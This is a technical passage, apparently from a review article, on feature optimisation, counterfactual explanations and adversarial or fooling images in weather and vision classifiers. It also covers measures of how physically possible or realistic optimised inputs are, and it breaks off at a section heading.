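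This gave separate images of red, yellow and green peppers. For "movie theater" it gave rows of seats inside and the façade outside, and for "grocery store" it gave shelves of produce, a cashier and a shopfront. For some of the "grocery store" images, the network's top prediction was "custard apple" or "fig", and "grocery store" came second. Many training photographs of grocery stores show little except fruit, which helps explain this result. A pattern in an input optimised for one class may therefore be stronger evidence for another.

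However, the seed for red peppers, an average of 15 photographs, is already a reddish blur, so the colour of the final image comes at least partly from the photographs. The images show what the network adds to the seed for each kind of pepper, but they are weaker evidence that it distinguishes the kinds by itself.

Random seeds avoid this problem but are less likely to separate the kinds, since they often converge on the same image. Researchers still use several. For example, *Investigation of cardinality classification for bacterial colony counting using explainable artificial intelligence* (2026) optimises eight images from random noise for each unit it examines. If the eight images differ, the unit probably responds to more than one thing. Even if they are alike, the unit may still respond to other things, because gradient ascent finds only a local maximum and all eight searches may have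 reached the same one.

McGovern and colleagues point out that sensitivity to the seed, usually a drawback, becomes an advantage when the seeds are real storms, because it yields many different answers. However, they published averages over a hundred storms, and averaging can blend those answers together again. They also looked at the results of their interpretation methods for individual storms and found them broadly similar to the averages.

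Gustav and colleagues' second method also starts from groups of real examples, but uses them to set the target instead of the seed. They grouped real tissue images by their activations in a middle layer, averaged the activations in each group and optimised an image to reproduce each average. For the nine tissue classes, agreement on these images was 0.58, compared with 0.31 for the images that maximised a class score. The comparison is loose because the two sets came from different layers, but it suggests that targets taken from real data give more recognisable images than maximising a class score does.

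### Whether the classifier uses the pattern on real inputs

An optimised input also does not show which of its parts matter most, as Toms and colleagues acknowledge. One way to address this is to map where the network responds within the synthetic image, as *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) does for features from a network that analyses images of patients' neurons. But such a map describes the synthetic image, and the question is usually about real images.

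Attribution methods take one real example and divide the credit for its score among its parts. Toms and colleagues used layerwise relevance propagation, which starts from the score and passes it back through the network, layer by layer, until every cell of the map has a share. The shares shifted between the eastern and central Pacific for the two types of El Niño, a difference that the optimised input could not show. Averaged over all 337 El Niño months, the shares were concentrated in the tropical Pacific, and the Atlantic did not stand out. This suggests that the Atlantic anomalies in the optimised map can raise the score but play little part in classifying real months.

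The two methods are less independent than they look, however. For the last step back to the input, Toms and colleagues used the rule

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (wᵢⱼ² / Σₖ wₖⱼ²) Rⱼ,

where Rᵢ is the share of cell i, Rⱼ is the share of hidden node j, wᵢⱼ is the weight between them, and k runs over all the cells. The temperature in cell i does not appear in this last step. For a given set of node shares, an Atlantic cell gets the same credit whether its water is warm, cold or average. Both methods therefore draw on the same eight maps of weights, but the rule squares the weights. With a single hidden node, a cell whose weight is 30% of the largest would appear at 30% of full strength in the optimised map and at only 9% in the attribution map. Some of the disagreement about the Atlantic may come from this squaring. A more direct check would be to set the Atlantic anomalies to zero in the real test months and see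 whether any classification changes.

Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, tested explanation methods on a problem where the correct results can be calculated. They trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that meteorologists use as a standard example of chaos, and used the equations to work out what each method should find. The methods measure different things, so a disagreement between two of them does not show that either is wrong. Higgs and colleagues also warn that an explanation can match a scientist's expectations and still misdescribe the model, which is a risk whenever someone judges an optimised storm by how closely it matches textbook descriptions.

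High accuracy does not remove that risk. The Lorenz network's forecasts explained 99.99% of the variance in the test data, yet its sensitivities, the rates at which its output changes with each input, could differ most from the true ones where its forecasts were best. Higgs and colleagues studied a network that predicts continuous values, and a classifier may behave differently. But feature optimisation follows these sensitivities at each step, so their errors can accumulate in the optimised input even when the model predicts real data almost perfectly.

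## Why the search leaves the set of possible inputs

Four premises explain why feature optimisation so often ends at an input that could not exist:

1. Training constrains a classifier only where there are data.
2. A classifier models how likely the class is given the input, but not how likely the input is.
3. The gradient generally has components that point away from the data manifold.
4. Nothing in the plain objective pulls the search back.

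These premises do not settle whether the strange patterns the search adds are meaningless. Some researchers argue that many of them are real regularities that people cannot see.

### Two radar cells

An invented example with two inputs illustrates the premises. Two neighbouring radar cells record the values a and b, in standard deviations from their averages. The cells are so close together that a = b in every real storm. A linear classifier gives each storm the logit w₁a + w₂b.

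Because the two cells always have equal values, the training data determine only the sum of the two weights. A classifier with weights (0.5, 0.5) and one with weights (2, −1) give every real storm the same logit, so testing on real storms cannot distinguish them. Training does not favour the more sensible pair, because each update changes the weights in proportion to their inputs, and equal inputs change both weights by the same amount. The difference between the weights therefore stays at its random starting value, unless a penalty on large weights gradually shrinks it.

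*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) studies the same effect in networks with one hidden layer, for data that occupy a flat, low-dimensional part of the input space. It found, according to *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (2023), that the gradients pointing out of this flat region are large and that training hardly changes them. Real data lie on a more curved region, so training probably affects gradients in more directions than in this simplified setting.

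Suppose we start at a = b = 0 and search for an input with a logit of 5 (p = 0.993). With weights (2, −1), the gradient is the sum of (0.5, 0.5), which keeps the cells equal, and (1.5, −1.5), which drives them apart and makes up 90% of the gradient's squared length. The nearest input with a logit of 5 is a = 2, b = −1, which no storm can produce. With weights (0.5, 0.5), the search ends at a = b = 5. The cells are equal, but both are five standard deviations above average, which is far beyond almost any real storm.

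Even an ideal classifier would not keep the search within the real data. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) proves that the gradient of a Bayes-optimal classifier, one that always gives the true class probabilities, lies along the data manifold. But a search that follows this gradient can still go past the edge of the data. In the fog example, real air fills the whole region where the dewpoint is no higher than the temperature, so the data vary in every direction, and the search leaves by crossing the edge of that region.

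The classifier's output may stay the same when this happens. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes images altered so heavily that CLIP, an image-text matching model used as a stand-in for human viewers, recognised only 33% of them. The classifier under attack, a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet photographs, still classified 100% of the images correctly.

Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, write out the term that the plain search lacks. The joint probability of an input and a class is p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x), and a search that respects both factors takes steps of the form

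x ← x + ε₁ ∂log p(x)/∂x + ε₂ ∂log p(y | x)/∂x + noise.

The ε₁ term moves the input towards something more typical of the data, and the ε₂ term moves it towards the chosen class. The noise adds variety. Plain feature optimisation sets both ε₁ and the noise to zero.

The distance term in a counterfactual's objective pulls the search back towards the seed, but the seed is only one point on the manifold, so the search can still leave the manifold. For a storm with a = b = 1 and the weights (2, −1), the nearest input on the decision boundary is a = 0.6, b = 1.2. This is a smaller change than the class extreme needed, but the input is still impossible. A blog post, *Why Better Models Can Create Stranger Counterfactuals*, adds that when two classes are far apart, reaching the boundary can push an example into the extreme tail of its own class. In that case, there may be no plausible counterfactual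 even with a good model of the data.

### Many small changes

With two inputs, the search has to change at least one of them visibly. With thousands, it can spread the change so thinly that nobody would notice. Take a linear classifier for the tornado network's radar grid of 49,152 numbers, and suppose that its weights average 0.01 in size. If the search shifts every input by 0.01 standard deviations, each in the direction that lowers the score, the logit falls by

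49,152 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 4.9.

A probability of 0.992 corresponds to a logit of 4.8, so the new logit is about −0.1 and the probability about 0.48. The prediction has flipped, although no input has moved by more than a hundredth of its usual variation.

The signs of the shifts matter as much as the number of inputs. If the signs were random and all the weights were the same size, most of the effects would cancel, and the logit would typically change by only 0.01 × 0.01 × √49,152 ≈ 0.02. This is why ordinary noise can have little effect on a classifier's output even when the classifier is very sensitive to shifts found by a search.

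The weights need not stay at 0.01 as the number of inputs grows, so it is fairer to compare the change in the logit with how much the logit normally varies between storms. If the n inputs were independent and had weights of equal size, the shift would move the logit by 0.01√n standard deviations. That is 2.2 standard deviations for the radar grid but only 0.1 for a classifier with 100 inputs. Real radar cells are strongly correlated, which changes these figures. For example, a checkerboard of positive and negative weights nearly cancels out on a smooth storm, so it barely affects normal predictions, but a search can still exploit it.

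Neural networks are nonlinear, but often close to linear over short distances. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) notes that later researchers considered linearity insufficient to explain adversarial examples and pointed to decision boundaries close to the data manifold.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how varied a network's confident inputs are. They started from images of random noise and raised the probability of one class until it passed 0.9. For the resulting images they calculated the participation ratio,

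(Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ²,

where the λⱼ are the variances along the principal directions of the sample. The ratio is 1 if the images vary in only one direction, and equals the number of inputs if they vary equally in all of them. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 3,072 inputs each, it was about 3,060. For real photographs of a single class it was about 10.

This comparison probably exaggerates the gap. Random noise already has a participation ratio close to the maximum, so images that moved only slightly from their starting points would still have a high ratio. CLIP produced much the same result with a prompt of random letters as with meaningful prompts. People can still recognise a cat in a noisy photograph, so the images that people would call a cat are much more varied than actual photographs of cats. The experiment still suggests that a search can turn almost any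 noise into an image that the model confidently labels "cat" while leaving most of the noise in place.

Salvatore and colleagues also compared 18 networks and found that those with lower-dimensional sets of confident images were more robust to attack. This fits their view that the size of these sets causes the vulnerability, although a difference in training could cause both.

### Fooling images

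Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, had hoped to generate recognisable pictures. They used AlexNet, a classifier trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, and LeNet, which reads handwritten digits. An evolutionary algorithm stored the highest-scoring image found so far for each class. It repeatedly changed one of these images at random and kept the result for any class in which it beat the stored image. The algorithm used only the classifier's scores, so it needed no gradients.

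The search used two representations of the images. In one, the algorithm changed each pixel separately, which gave images like television static. In the other, a small network calculated each pixel's colour from its position, which gave patterns with symmetry and repetition. People had already used the second representation to breed recognisable pictures by hand, so it could produce them.

For digits, both representations produced images that looked nothing like digits but reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations. For ImageNet, the regular patterns reached a median of 88% after 5,000 generations. Static reached a median of only 22% after 20,000 generations, although it passed 99% for 45 of the 1,000 classes. Gradient ascent, starting from the average ImageNet photograph plus a little noise, also produced mostly unrecognisable images with 99.99% confidence.

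Nguyen and colleagues' main explanation is that a classifier divides up the whole input space, so the region it assigns to a class can be much larger than the part real examples occupy.

However, many of the images bore some resemblance to their labels. The "baseball" image had red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" image had a grid of buttons. Many repeated one element, and removing some of the copies often lowered the classifier's confidence slightly. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer would give to adversarial images. They did well above chance on most of the images. So at least some of these images contain real features of the class, in an arrangement that no real object has.

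The search may be partly responsible for such arrangements. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues point out that when a search changes each pixel independently, it can add another local feature much more easily than it can build a coherent object. A picture of scattered pepper fragments therefore does not prove that the network never learned the shape of a whole pepper.

Nguyen and colleagues also retrained their networks with the fooling images as a separate class. This did not help for digits, even after 15 rounds of retraining. For ImageNet, the network's median confidence in newly evolved patterns fell from 88% to 12%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable hand-bred pictures in the fooling class, so it seems to have learned to detect this style of image rather than to assign low confidence to unfamiliar inputs in general.

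### Recent vision models

AlexNet dates from 2012, and later networks are far more accurate. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated the experiments on AlexNet and two newer designs, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They also added a simpler search that starts from a black image, changes one randomly chosen colour value at a time and keeps each change that raises the class score. The table gives the median confidence over the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

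| Search | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved patterns, original settings | 91% | 52% | 79% |
| Evolved static, original settings | 26% | 29% | 95% |
| Single changes to a black image | 97% | 98% | 99.6% |

The simple search changed less than 4% of the image. ViT-B/16, the newest of the three, was the easiest to fool in most of the tests. When the evolutionary search for static had about six times as many tries, its median on AlexNet rose from 26% to 99.9%, so the original experiment's figure was low mainly because the search was short.

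Retraining with a fooling class again gave little protection. The simple search still reached medians of 97% or more, though it had three times as many tries as before. Gupta and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each network, which is a weak test of what retraining could achieve.

In *SPOOK*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) applied nearly the same search to two widely used image encoders, OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP) and DINOv3 (which learns from images alone). An image encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, so that similar images get similar lists. They started from a white image and tried to make it match one of 1,000 ImageNet classes more closely than any other. They succeeded for 94% of classes with OpenCLIP and 86% with DINOv3. For OpenCLIP, the search changed only about 440 of the image's 150,528 numbers. The resulting images were white with a few coloured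 dots, and their average similarity to the class description was 0.33, compared with 0.27 for real photographs.

When the researchers gradually blended a dotted image into a real photograph of the same class, the score usually fell sharply, then recovered as the blend neared the photograph. This suggests that the dots raise the score in a different way from the photograph and are not simply a faint version of the class.

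These results show that the problem has persisted through more than a decade of progress in computer vision. Neither study tested the large commercial systems that answer questions about images, and those systems may behave differently.

### Patterns that predict the class but that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many of these strange inputs are not errors. In their view, real data contain patterns that predict the class well but that people cannot see, and training a classifier for accuracy does not discourage it from using them.

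"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, so it tends to have the same sign as the class. It is robust if the average stays positive even when an adversary makes the worst possible small change to each input. Useful features that fail this test are "non-robust".

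A small change to the radar example shows how such a feature could arise. Suppose the two cells do differ by 0.01, with a larger than b in every storm that produces a tornado and smaller in every other storm. A classifier with the logit 500(a − b) then gives 5 for tornadic storms and −5 for the rest, so it is always right. Lowering a by 0.02 in a tornadic storm takes the predicted probability of a tornado from 0.993 to 0.007. The prediction flips because the sign of a − b really does distinguish the two kinds of storm, even though the change looks like meaningless noise.

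Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea with an experiment on relabelled images:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on normal photographs.
2. Give each training photograph a new target class, and add a small adversarial change so that the classifier assigns it to that class. A photograph of a dog might now get the label "cat", although to people it still shows a dog.
3. Replace the correct label with the target class.
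4. Train a new network from scratch on the altered photographs and their new labels.
5. Test the new network on normal photographs with their correct labels.

One version assigned the target classes at random. The other gave every photograph of a class the same wrong label, so every dog might be labelled "cat". A network trained on this second version that relied on visible shapes would learn to call real dogs cats, and should do worse than guessing.

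| Training data | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|
| Normal photographs | 95.3% |
| Altered photographs, random wrong labels | 63.3% |
| Altered photographs, consistent wrong labels | 43.7% |

Guessing would give 10%. The 43.7% with consistent labels is the more striking result because everything visible in the training data pointed to the wrong class, so visible features could only have lowered accuracy. With random labels, the adversarial changes might have included faint traces of visible features, and a follow-up by Gabriel Goh that Ilyas and colleagues cite found that such traces could account for a small part of the accuracy.

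The objection has limits, however. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not use such features, and that networks cannot learn anything general from those examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful for learning in general. *On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) summarises the reply to Ilyas and colleagues as the claim that non-robust features may be shortcuts that only work for a particular kind of training. Even where non-robust features predict the class, a network may not need them. *Feature Averaging* (2024) describes a setting in which networks provably learn non-robust features although more robust ones are available.

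A real pattern can also lead to an impossible input, as with the dewpoint in the fog example. Even if a − b never exceeds 0.01 in real storms, a search for a class extreme will push it to 1 or 10.

### Decision boundaries close to the data

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, look for the cause outside the data manifold. They picture the manifold as a horizontal sheet, with cats in some places and guacamole in others, and height as all the directions in which real images do not vary. They argue that training first pulls the decision boundary very close to the whole sheet, then makes shallow dents in the boundary so that it passes just below the cats and just above the guacamole. It does not form a vertical wall between the classes, which would be a natural way to separate them. The classifier labels everything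 above the boundary as cat.

The network then classifies a cat image as "guacamole" if the image moves a short distance down off the sheet, without moving along it to where the guacamole images are. This explains why adversarial changes are so small and why they look like noise instead of guacamole. Shamir and colleagues think networks tend to end up with this arrangement because a steep gradient perpendicular to the sheet lets them separate the classes with only gentle bends in the boundary.

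They can also explain the relabelling experiment without any hidden features. Suppose that the first network's boundary is one unit below the cats and one unit above the guacamole:

| | Where the cats are | Where the guacamole is |
|---|---|---|
| Height of real images | 0 | 0 |
| First network's boundary | −1 | +1 |
| Height of altered images | −2 | +2 |
| New label of altered images | guacamole | cat |
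| Second network's boundary | −1 | +1 |

The second network has to put its boundary above the altered cats and below the altered guacamole. If it bends the boundary as the table shows, the result is nearly the same as the first network's boundary and classifies real images correctly. But a flat boundary at height 0 would separate the altered images just as well and would be useless on real ones. The explanation therefore depends on Shamir and colleagues' claim that training first pulls the boundary towards the altered images.

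Their measurements offer some support. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell quickly, then stopped falling. They also split adversarial changes into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part was almost enough to flip the class by itself. The part along the manifold hardly affected the logits, but it looked meaningful. For example, when the attack changed an 8 into a 2, this part began to open the loops of the 8.

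However, Shamir and colleagues found the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images, discarding fine detail, and then reconstructs them. An autoencoder for the two radar cells would probably drop the difference of 0.01, which would then count as perpendicular to the manifold even if it predicted every tornado. The split therefore fits both accounts. Shamir and colleagues associate the perpendicular directions with non-robust features and call the two views complementary. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) analyses an intermediate case, in which the classes also have different averages in the off-manifold directions.

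### Evidence that could separate the two accounts

The most direct test would measure how strongly the pattern that an attack adds is already present in unaltered, held-out images. If Ilyas and colleagues are right about that pattern, its strength should predict the class, even among images whose visible content is similar, and removing it should make the classifier less accurate. If the pattern is only a leftover of training, its strength should hardly vary between real images, and removing it should not affect accuracy. The relabelling experiment does not settle this, because it measures what a network can learn from altered images.

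Transfer between models also favours the explanation based on real features, because networks share the regularities in the data but not their random starting weights. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on their relabelled images. Adversarial examples from the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those images. Shamir and colleagues list transfer as the main problem that their model leaves open.

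Unrecognisable images seem to transfer less well. When Nguyen and colleagues compared two AlexNets that differed only in their random starting weights, the networks agreed on the label for 64% of the evolved ImageNet patterns, but both were at least 99% confident for only 6%. In the more recent work on encoders, Gupta and colleagues found only weak transfer between OpenCLIP and DINOv3, although these models also differ in how they learn. Small changes to real images may therefore rely more on true regularities, and images built from scratch more on the quirks of one network, but the experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

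Researchers can run a clearer test on weather data than on photographs, because they can use physical laws to identify some off-manifold directions exactly, without an autoencoder. For example, part of the change to the optimised hailstorm made the air layers thinner and warmer at the same time. Real air cannot vary in that way, so that part cannot reflect a regularity of real storms. It could still reflect a regularity in the dataset if measurement errors or the simulation break the physical law slightly, so a researcher would first have to check the training data for such violations.

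## Kinds of impossibility and how they are measured

The optimised hailstorm broke a physical law because its air layers were thinner but warmer. A picture of scattered pepper fragments is also unrealistic, but it is physically possible, since anyone could cut up a pepper and photograph the pieces. A measure that detects one of these faults can easily miss the other.

### Five ways to be unrealistic

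An optimised input can fail in at least five ways:

1. A value can be out of range. A relative humidity of −5% is impossible, because air cannot contain less than no water vapour. This also happens in forecasting. The blog post *Physical Constraints in ML Weather Forecasting* describes a correction that sets negative humidity and rainfall in machine-learned forecasts to zero.
2. A relation between variables can break. A temperature of 18 °C and a dewpoint of 20 °C are both ordinary values, but they do not occur together in ordinary air.
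3. Permitted values can form an unlikely combination. Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, imagine a house that a model values below £500,000. Adding bedrooms without adding any floor area lifts the valuation above that mark, but houses worth more than £500,000 rarely look like this.
4. The transition can be impossible. A loan applicant aged 40 cannot become 35, although applicants of both ages exist. This failure concerns a pair of inputs, so it can only arise when the search starts from a real case.
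5. The whole can be meaningless. Every word in a text or pixel in an image may be permitted, and yet nobody would write the text and the image shows no coherent object.

*Physics-constrained postprocessing of surface temperature and humidity* (Zanetta and Nerini, 2022) calls forecasts "physically consistent" if they respect physical principles and the dependencies between variables. An input with out-of-range values or broken relations between variables violates this standard and is physically impossible, whereas an unlikely combination of values is only implausible. A meaningless image is usually possible as data, because a camera pointed at a screen of static would record it, but it is not an example of the class. Whether an impossible transition matters depends on the counterfactual's purpose. "Become five years younger" is useless as advice, but the same counterfactual could show that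 the classifier penalises age.

### Rare inputs and impossible inputs

Distance from the real data does not reliably measure impossibility, as the fog example shows. Suppose the training data include saturated air at 19 °C, and the warmest fog in them formed at 24 °C. If a record-breaking fog then forms at 27 °C, it is outside the temperature range of the fogs in the data but physically possible.

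| Input | Temperature and dewpoint (°C) | Distance to nearest real example (°C) | Dewpoint minus temperature (°C) | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record-breaking fog | 27 and 27 | 4.2 | 0 | Yes |
| Optimised input with p = 0.99 | 18.35 and 19.65 | 0.9 | 1.3 | Not in ordinary air |
| Air inside a cloud | 19 and 19.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Yes |

The record fog is more than four times as far from the data as the impossible air. A record-breaking storm raises the same problem, and forecasters often care most about such cases.

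The last row shows that the rule is an approximation. Cloud droplets grow in air that is slightly supersaturated, usually by less than 1%, which corresponds to a dewpoint about 0.1 or 0.2 °C above the temperature. Allowing the dewpoint to exceed the temperature by up to 0.2 °C would accept this air and still reject the optimised input.

A rule that caps relative humidity at 100% rejects values that occur in the real atmosphere if the dataset measures humidity with respect to ice. Aircraft leave persistent contrails in regions that are supersaturated with respect to ice (Antonopoulos, Juvin-Quarroz and Boucher, 2025, *Hybrid Machine Learning Model for Bias Correction of UTLS Relative Humidity*). At −40 °C, air that is just saturated with respect to liquid water has a relative humidity of nearly 150% with respect to ice.

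Rules that researchers extract from data are even less like laws. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (Asael, Deutch and colleagues, 2026) uses rules that no example in a dataset breaks, such as "no home in Manhattan has more than four bedrooms". Such homes exist there, so this rule describes what is rare. Under another rule, if one of two properties of the same type has more bedrooms and more bathrooms, it must have at least as much floor area. The paper's four-property illustration includes a 704-square-foot Brooklyn flat with three bedrooms and two bathrooms. Because of that flat, the rule excludes every flat with one bedroom and one bathroom that is larger than 704 square feet, although such flats are possible.

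Asael and colleagues found that 55.9% to 100% of the counterfactuals from DiCE, a widely used method, broke such rules, depending on the dataset. This is good evidence that DiCE often produces combinations missing from the data. But the figures include both rare and impossible inputs, so the share of impossible ones may be much smaller.

### Distances and densities

The simplest measure of realism is the distance from the altered input to the nearest real examples. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, average the distances to the five nearest training examples. The result depends on the variables' units and the choice of distance. According to *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), researchers usually fall back on generic distances that ignore what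 the variables mean.

*Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) instead averages the distance to all training examples of the target class. This can give an input that lies between the real examples a better score than the examples themselves. Suppose the wind in one class of storm always blows at 10 m/s, but from any direction. These winds form a ring when plotted by their two components. Calm air, at the centre, is on average 10 m/s from the winds on the ring, while a real wind is on average 12.7 m/s from them. The score therefore ranks calm air as more plausible than any wind in the class.

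The local outlier factor compares the density of the data around an input with the density around its neighbours. It is roughly the input's average distance to its k nearest neighbours, divided by those neighbours' average distance to their own nearest neighbours. A value near 1 is normal, and a much larger value marks an outlier. If fog observations lie about 0.9 °C apart, the impossible air has a factor near 1 and passes. If they lie 0.1 °C apart, its factor is about 9, which is still lower than the record fog's factor of about 42.

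The result of such an outlier test also depends on the comparison set. According to a catalogue of evaluation measures from DFKI, the German Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence, researchers compare inputs with either the whole dataset or only the target class. The house with extra bedrooms is fairly close to the data as a whole, so only a comparison with the target class, expensive houses, would identify it as an outlier.

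A learned density model estimates how likely each input is. One type, the normalising flow, is a neural network that converts a simple distribution into that of the data through reversible steps, so one can calculate the density at any point. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of counterfactual methods, measures plausibility by the logarithm of this density. It fits the flow to examples grouped by the classifier's predictions, so a counterfactual can score well by resembling examples that the classifier gets wrong.

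A smooth density also tends to give some probability to physically impossible values. Suppose that in real fog the temperature exceeds the dewpoint by 0.3 °C on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, and never falls below it. A normal distribution with this mean and standard deviation would put the temperature below the dewpoint in 27% of cases. A flow can fit the limit more closely, but it will probably still give some probability to values beyond it.

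With many inputs, a high-density example may not even be typical. If the tornado network's 49,152 radar numbers were independent and each followed a standard normal distribution, the point of highest density would be the image with every number at its average. Nearly all real examples would lie about √49,152 ≈ 222 standard deviations from that point. A featureless average storm would therefore get a better density score than any real storm.

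### Autoencoder scores

Van Looveren and Klaise proposed two scores based on how well autoencoders reconstruct a counterfactual x′:

IM1 = ‖x′ − AE_t(x′)‖² / (‖x′ − AE_o(x′)‖² + ε)

IM2 = ‖AE_t(x′) − AE(x′)‖² / (‖x′‖₁ + ε)

AE_t is an autoencoder trained only on the target class, AE_o only on the original class, and AE on all classes. ‖x′‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of x′, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Lower is better for both IM1 and IM2. IM1 is low if x′ looks more like the target class than the original class, and IM2 is low if AE_t and AE reconstruct x′ similarly.

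In one example, a search changed a handwritten 5 until the classifier labelled it 3, although it still looked like a 5. The result had an IM1 of 1.81 and an IM2 of 0.15. A search with a different objective turned the same digit into a recognisable 6, with an IM1 of 1.04 and an IM2 of 0.12.

IM1 is a ratio, so it does not distinguish two good reconstructions from two bad ones. If each autoencoder reconstructed an image of static with an error of 100, the image's IM1 would be 1, slightly better than that of the recognisable 6. *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (2021) adds that some classes are easier to reconstruct than others, which lowers the score however realistic the image is. *DA-DGCEx* (2021) shows counterfactuals that look less realistic than those of a rival method but have a much lower IM1.

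IM2 ranked those examples correctly, but *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* cites evidence that the score fails to identify images from outside the data. One likely reason is that two autoencoders can produce similar bad reconstructions. The score also halves if an image becomes twice as bright and the difference between the reconstructions stays the same.

### Measures for images

The Fréchet distance compares two sets of images. A pretrained network turns each image into a list of features, and the measure then compares the means μ and covariances Σ of the two sets:

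‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

The measure describes a whole set of images, so a few absurd ones among many good ones barely change it. Counterfactuals that hardly differ from the original photographs can also score well against real images in general, even if they are adversarial. *CounterFlow* (2026) therefore calculates separate distances to the target and source classes. Images that only look like their source should be far from the target class. The measure also relies on a pretrained network, and features learned from photographs may not register a broken physical relation in weather data.

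Kareem, Bosman and colleagues, in *Does Target Class Matter?*, propose Moran's I, a statistic from geography that measures whether neighbouring pixels resemble each other:

I = (n/W) · Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σᵢ(xᵢ − x̄)²

Here n is the number of pixels, wᵢⱼ is 1 for neighbouring pixels and 0 otherwise, and W is the sum of these weights. A value near 1 means smooth patches, 0 means random static, and −1 means perfect alternation. In one example, a handwritten 7 had a value of 0.72, and a counterfactual with a checkerboard pattern in one corner had 0.45. Moran's I is therefore useful for detecting images made meaningless by static or alternating pixels, but a smooth blur that shows nothing would score very well.

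### Physical equations, second models and experts

The residual of a physical equation is the amount by which an input breaks it. For the fog classifier, it is the excess of dewpoint over temperature. For the hailstorm, one can use the equation for the thickness of an air layer,

h = (R/g) · T · ln(p₁/p₂),

where R is the gas constant for air, g is gravity, T is the layer's mean temperature in kelvin (with a small correction for moisture), and p₁ and p₂ are the pressures at its bottom and top. Between 850 and 700 hPa, each degree of warming adds about 5.7 m. If a search warms this layer by 2 °C but makes it 20 m thinner, the residual is about 31 m.

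Residuals are the most direct test for a broken relation, and a record does not score worse on them just for being rare. However, the test requires knowing the equation, and an input can satisfy the equation and still be implausible. Measurement error and rounding also leave residuals in real data, so a residual of 31 m can only be interpreted by comparing it with those of real storms.

Another test is whether a second, independently trained classifier assigns the same new label. Liedeker and colleagues multiply the two models' probabilities for the target class. The product can hide disagreement, since 0.98 × 0.5 and 0.7 × 0.7 are both 0.49. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) checks whether the second model assigns the target class. Using a second model can expose quirks of one network, but both models can make the same mistake. For example, a second fog classifier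 trained on the same data would also have had no examples of supersaturated air, and may give fog an equally high probability.

Experts can judge an input as a whole, which no formula does. *Development and Interpretation of a Neural Network-Based Synthetic Radar Reflectivity Estimator* (2020) describes feeding thousands of artificial temperature patterns to a network that estimates radar images from satellite data. The patterns that produced the strongest response resembled overshooting tops, where a powerful updraught pushes through the top of a storm, while many that produced a weak response looked unphysical. This is reassuring, but the researchers add that a cleverly constructed counterexample might still fool the network. All their patterns came from a formula with a few adjustable parameters, which allows far less freedom than a gradient search. An expert would also not notice a change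 spread thinly over thousands of numbers.

### Counterfactuals with no connection to real examples

A classifier may have small pockets in which it predicts a class without any real example of that class to support it. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, call a counterfactual "justified" if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example of its new class without crossing a decision boundary. They approximate the path by a chain of points, all with the same predicted class and each less than ε from the next. Their test for a case x runs as follows:

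1. Find the nearest correctly classified training example of another class, and draw a ball around x that just reaches it.
2. Sample many points in the ball, and keep those that the classifier assigns to that other class.
3. Link points that are less than ε apart. Any group that includes the training example is justified.
4. Widen the search to the next training example of that class, and continue until every remaining group is connected or has stopped growing.

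Across five combinations of data and classifier, 29% to 81% of test cases had unjustified counterfactuals nearby. On the Boston housing data, the figure was 63% for a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) and 29% for a support vector classifier, so how often these pockets occur depends heavily on the model. Laugel and colleagues then ran three counterfactual methods on the cases where more than a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. Between 63% and 100% of the results were justified, depending on the data and method, although none of the methods checked for unjustified pockets.

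A point can be connected to real data and still be unrealistic. The fog classifier's "fog" region is everything on one side of a straight line, so every point in it connects to real fog, including a temperature of −40 °C with a dewpoint of 40 °C. The test finds isolated quirks of a classifier but misses absurd extrapolations like this one. Laugel and colleagues designed it for data with few variables. In a space of 49,152 dimensions, no feasible number of samples would fill the ball.

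### What recent benchmarks found

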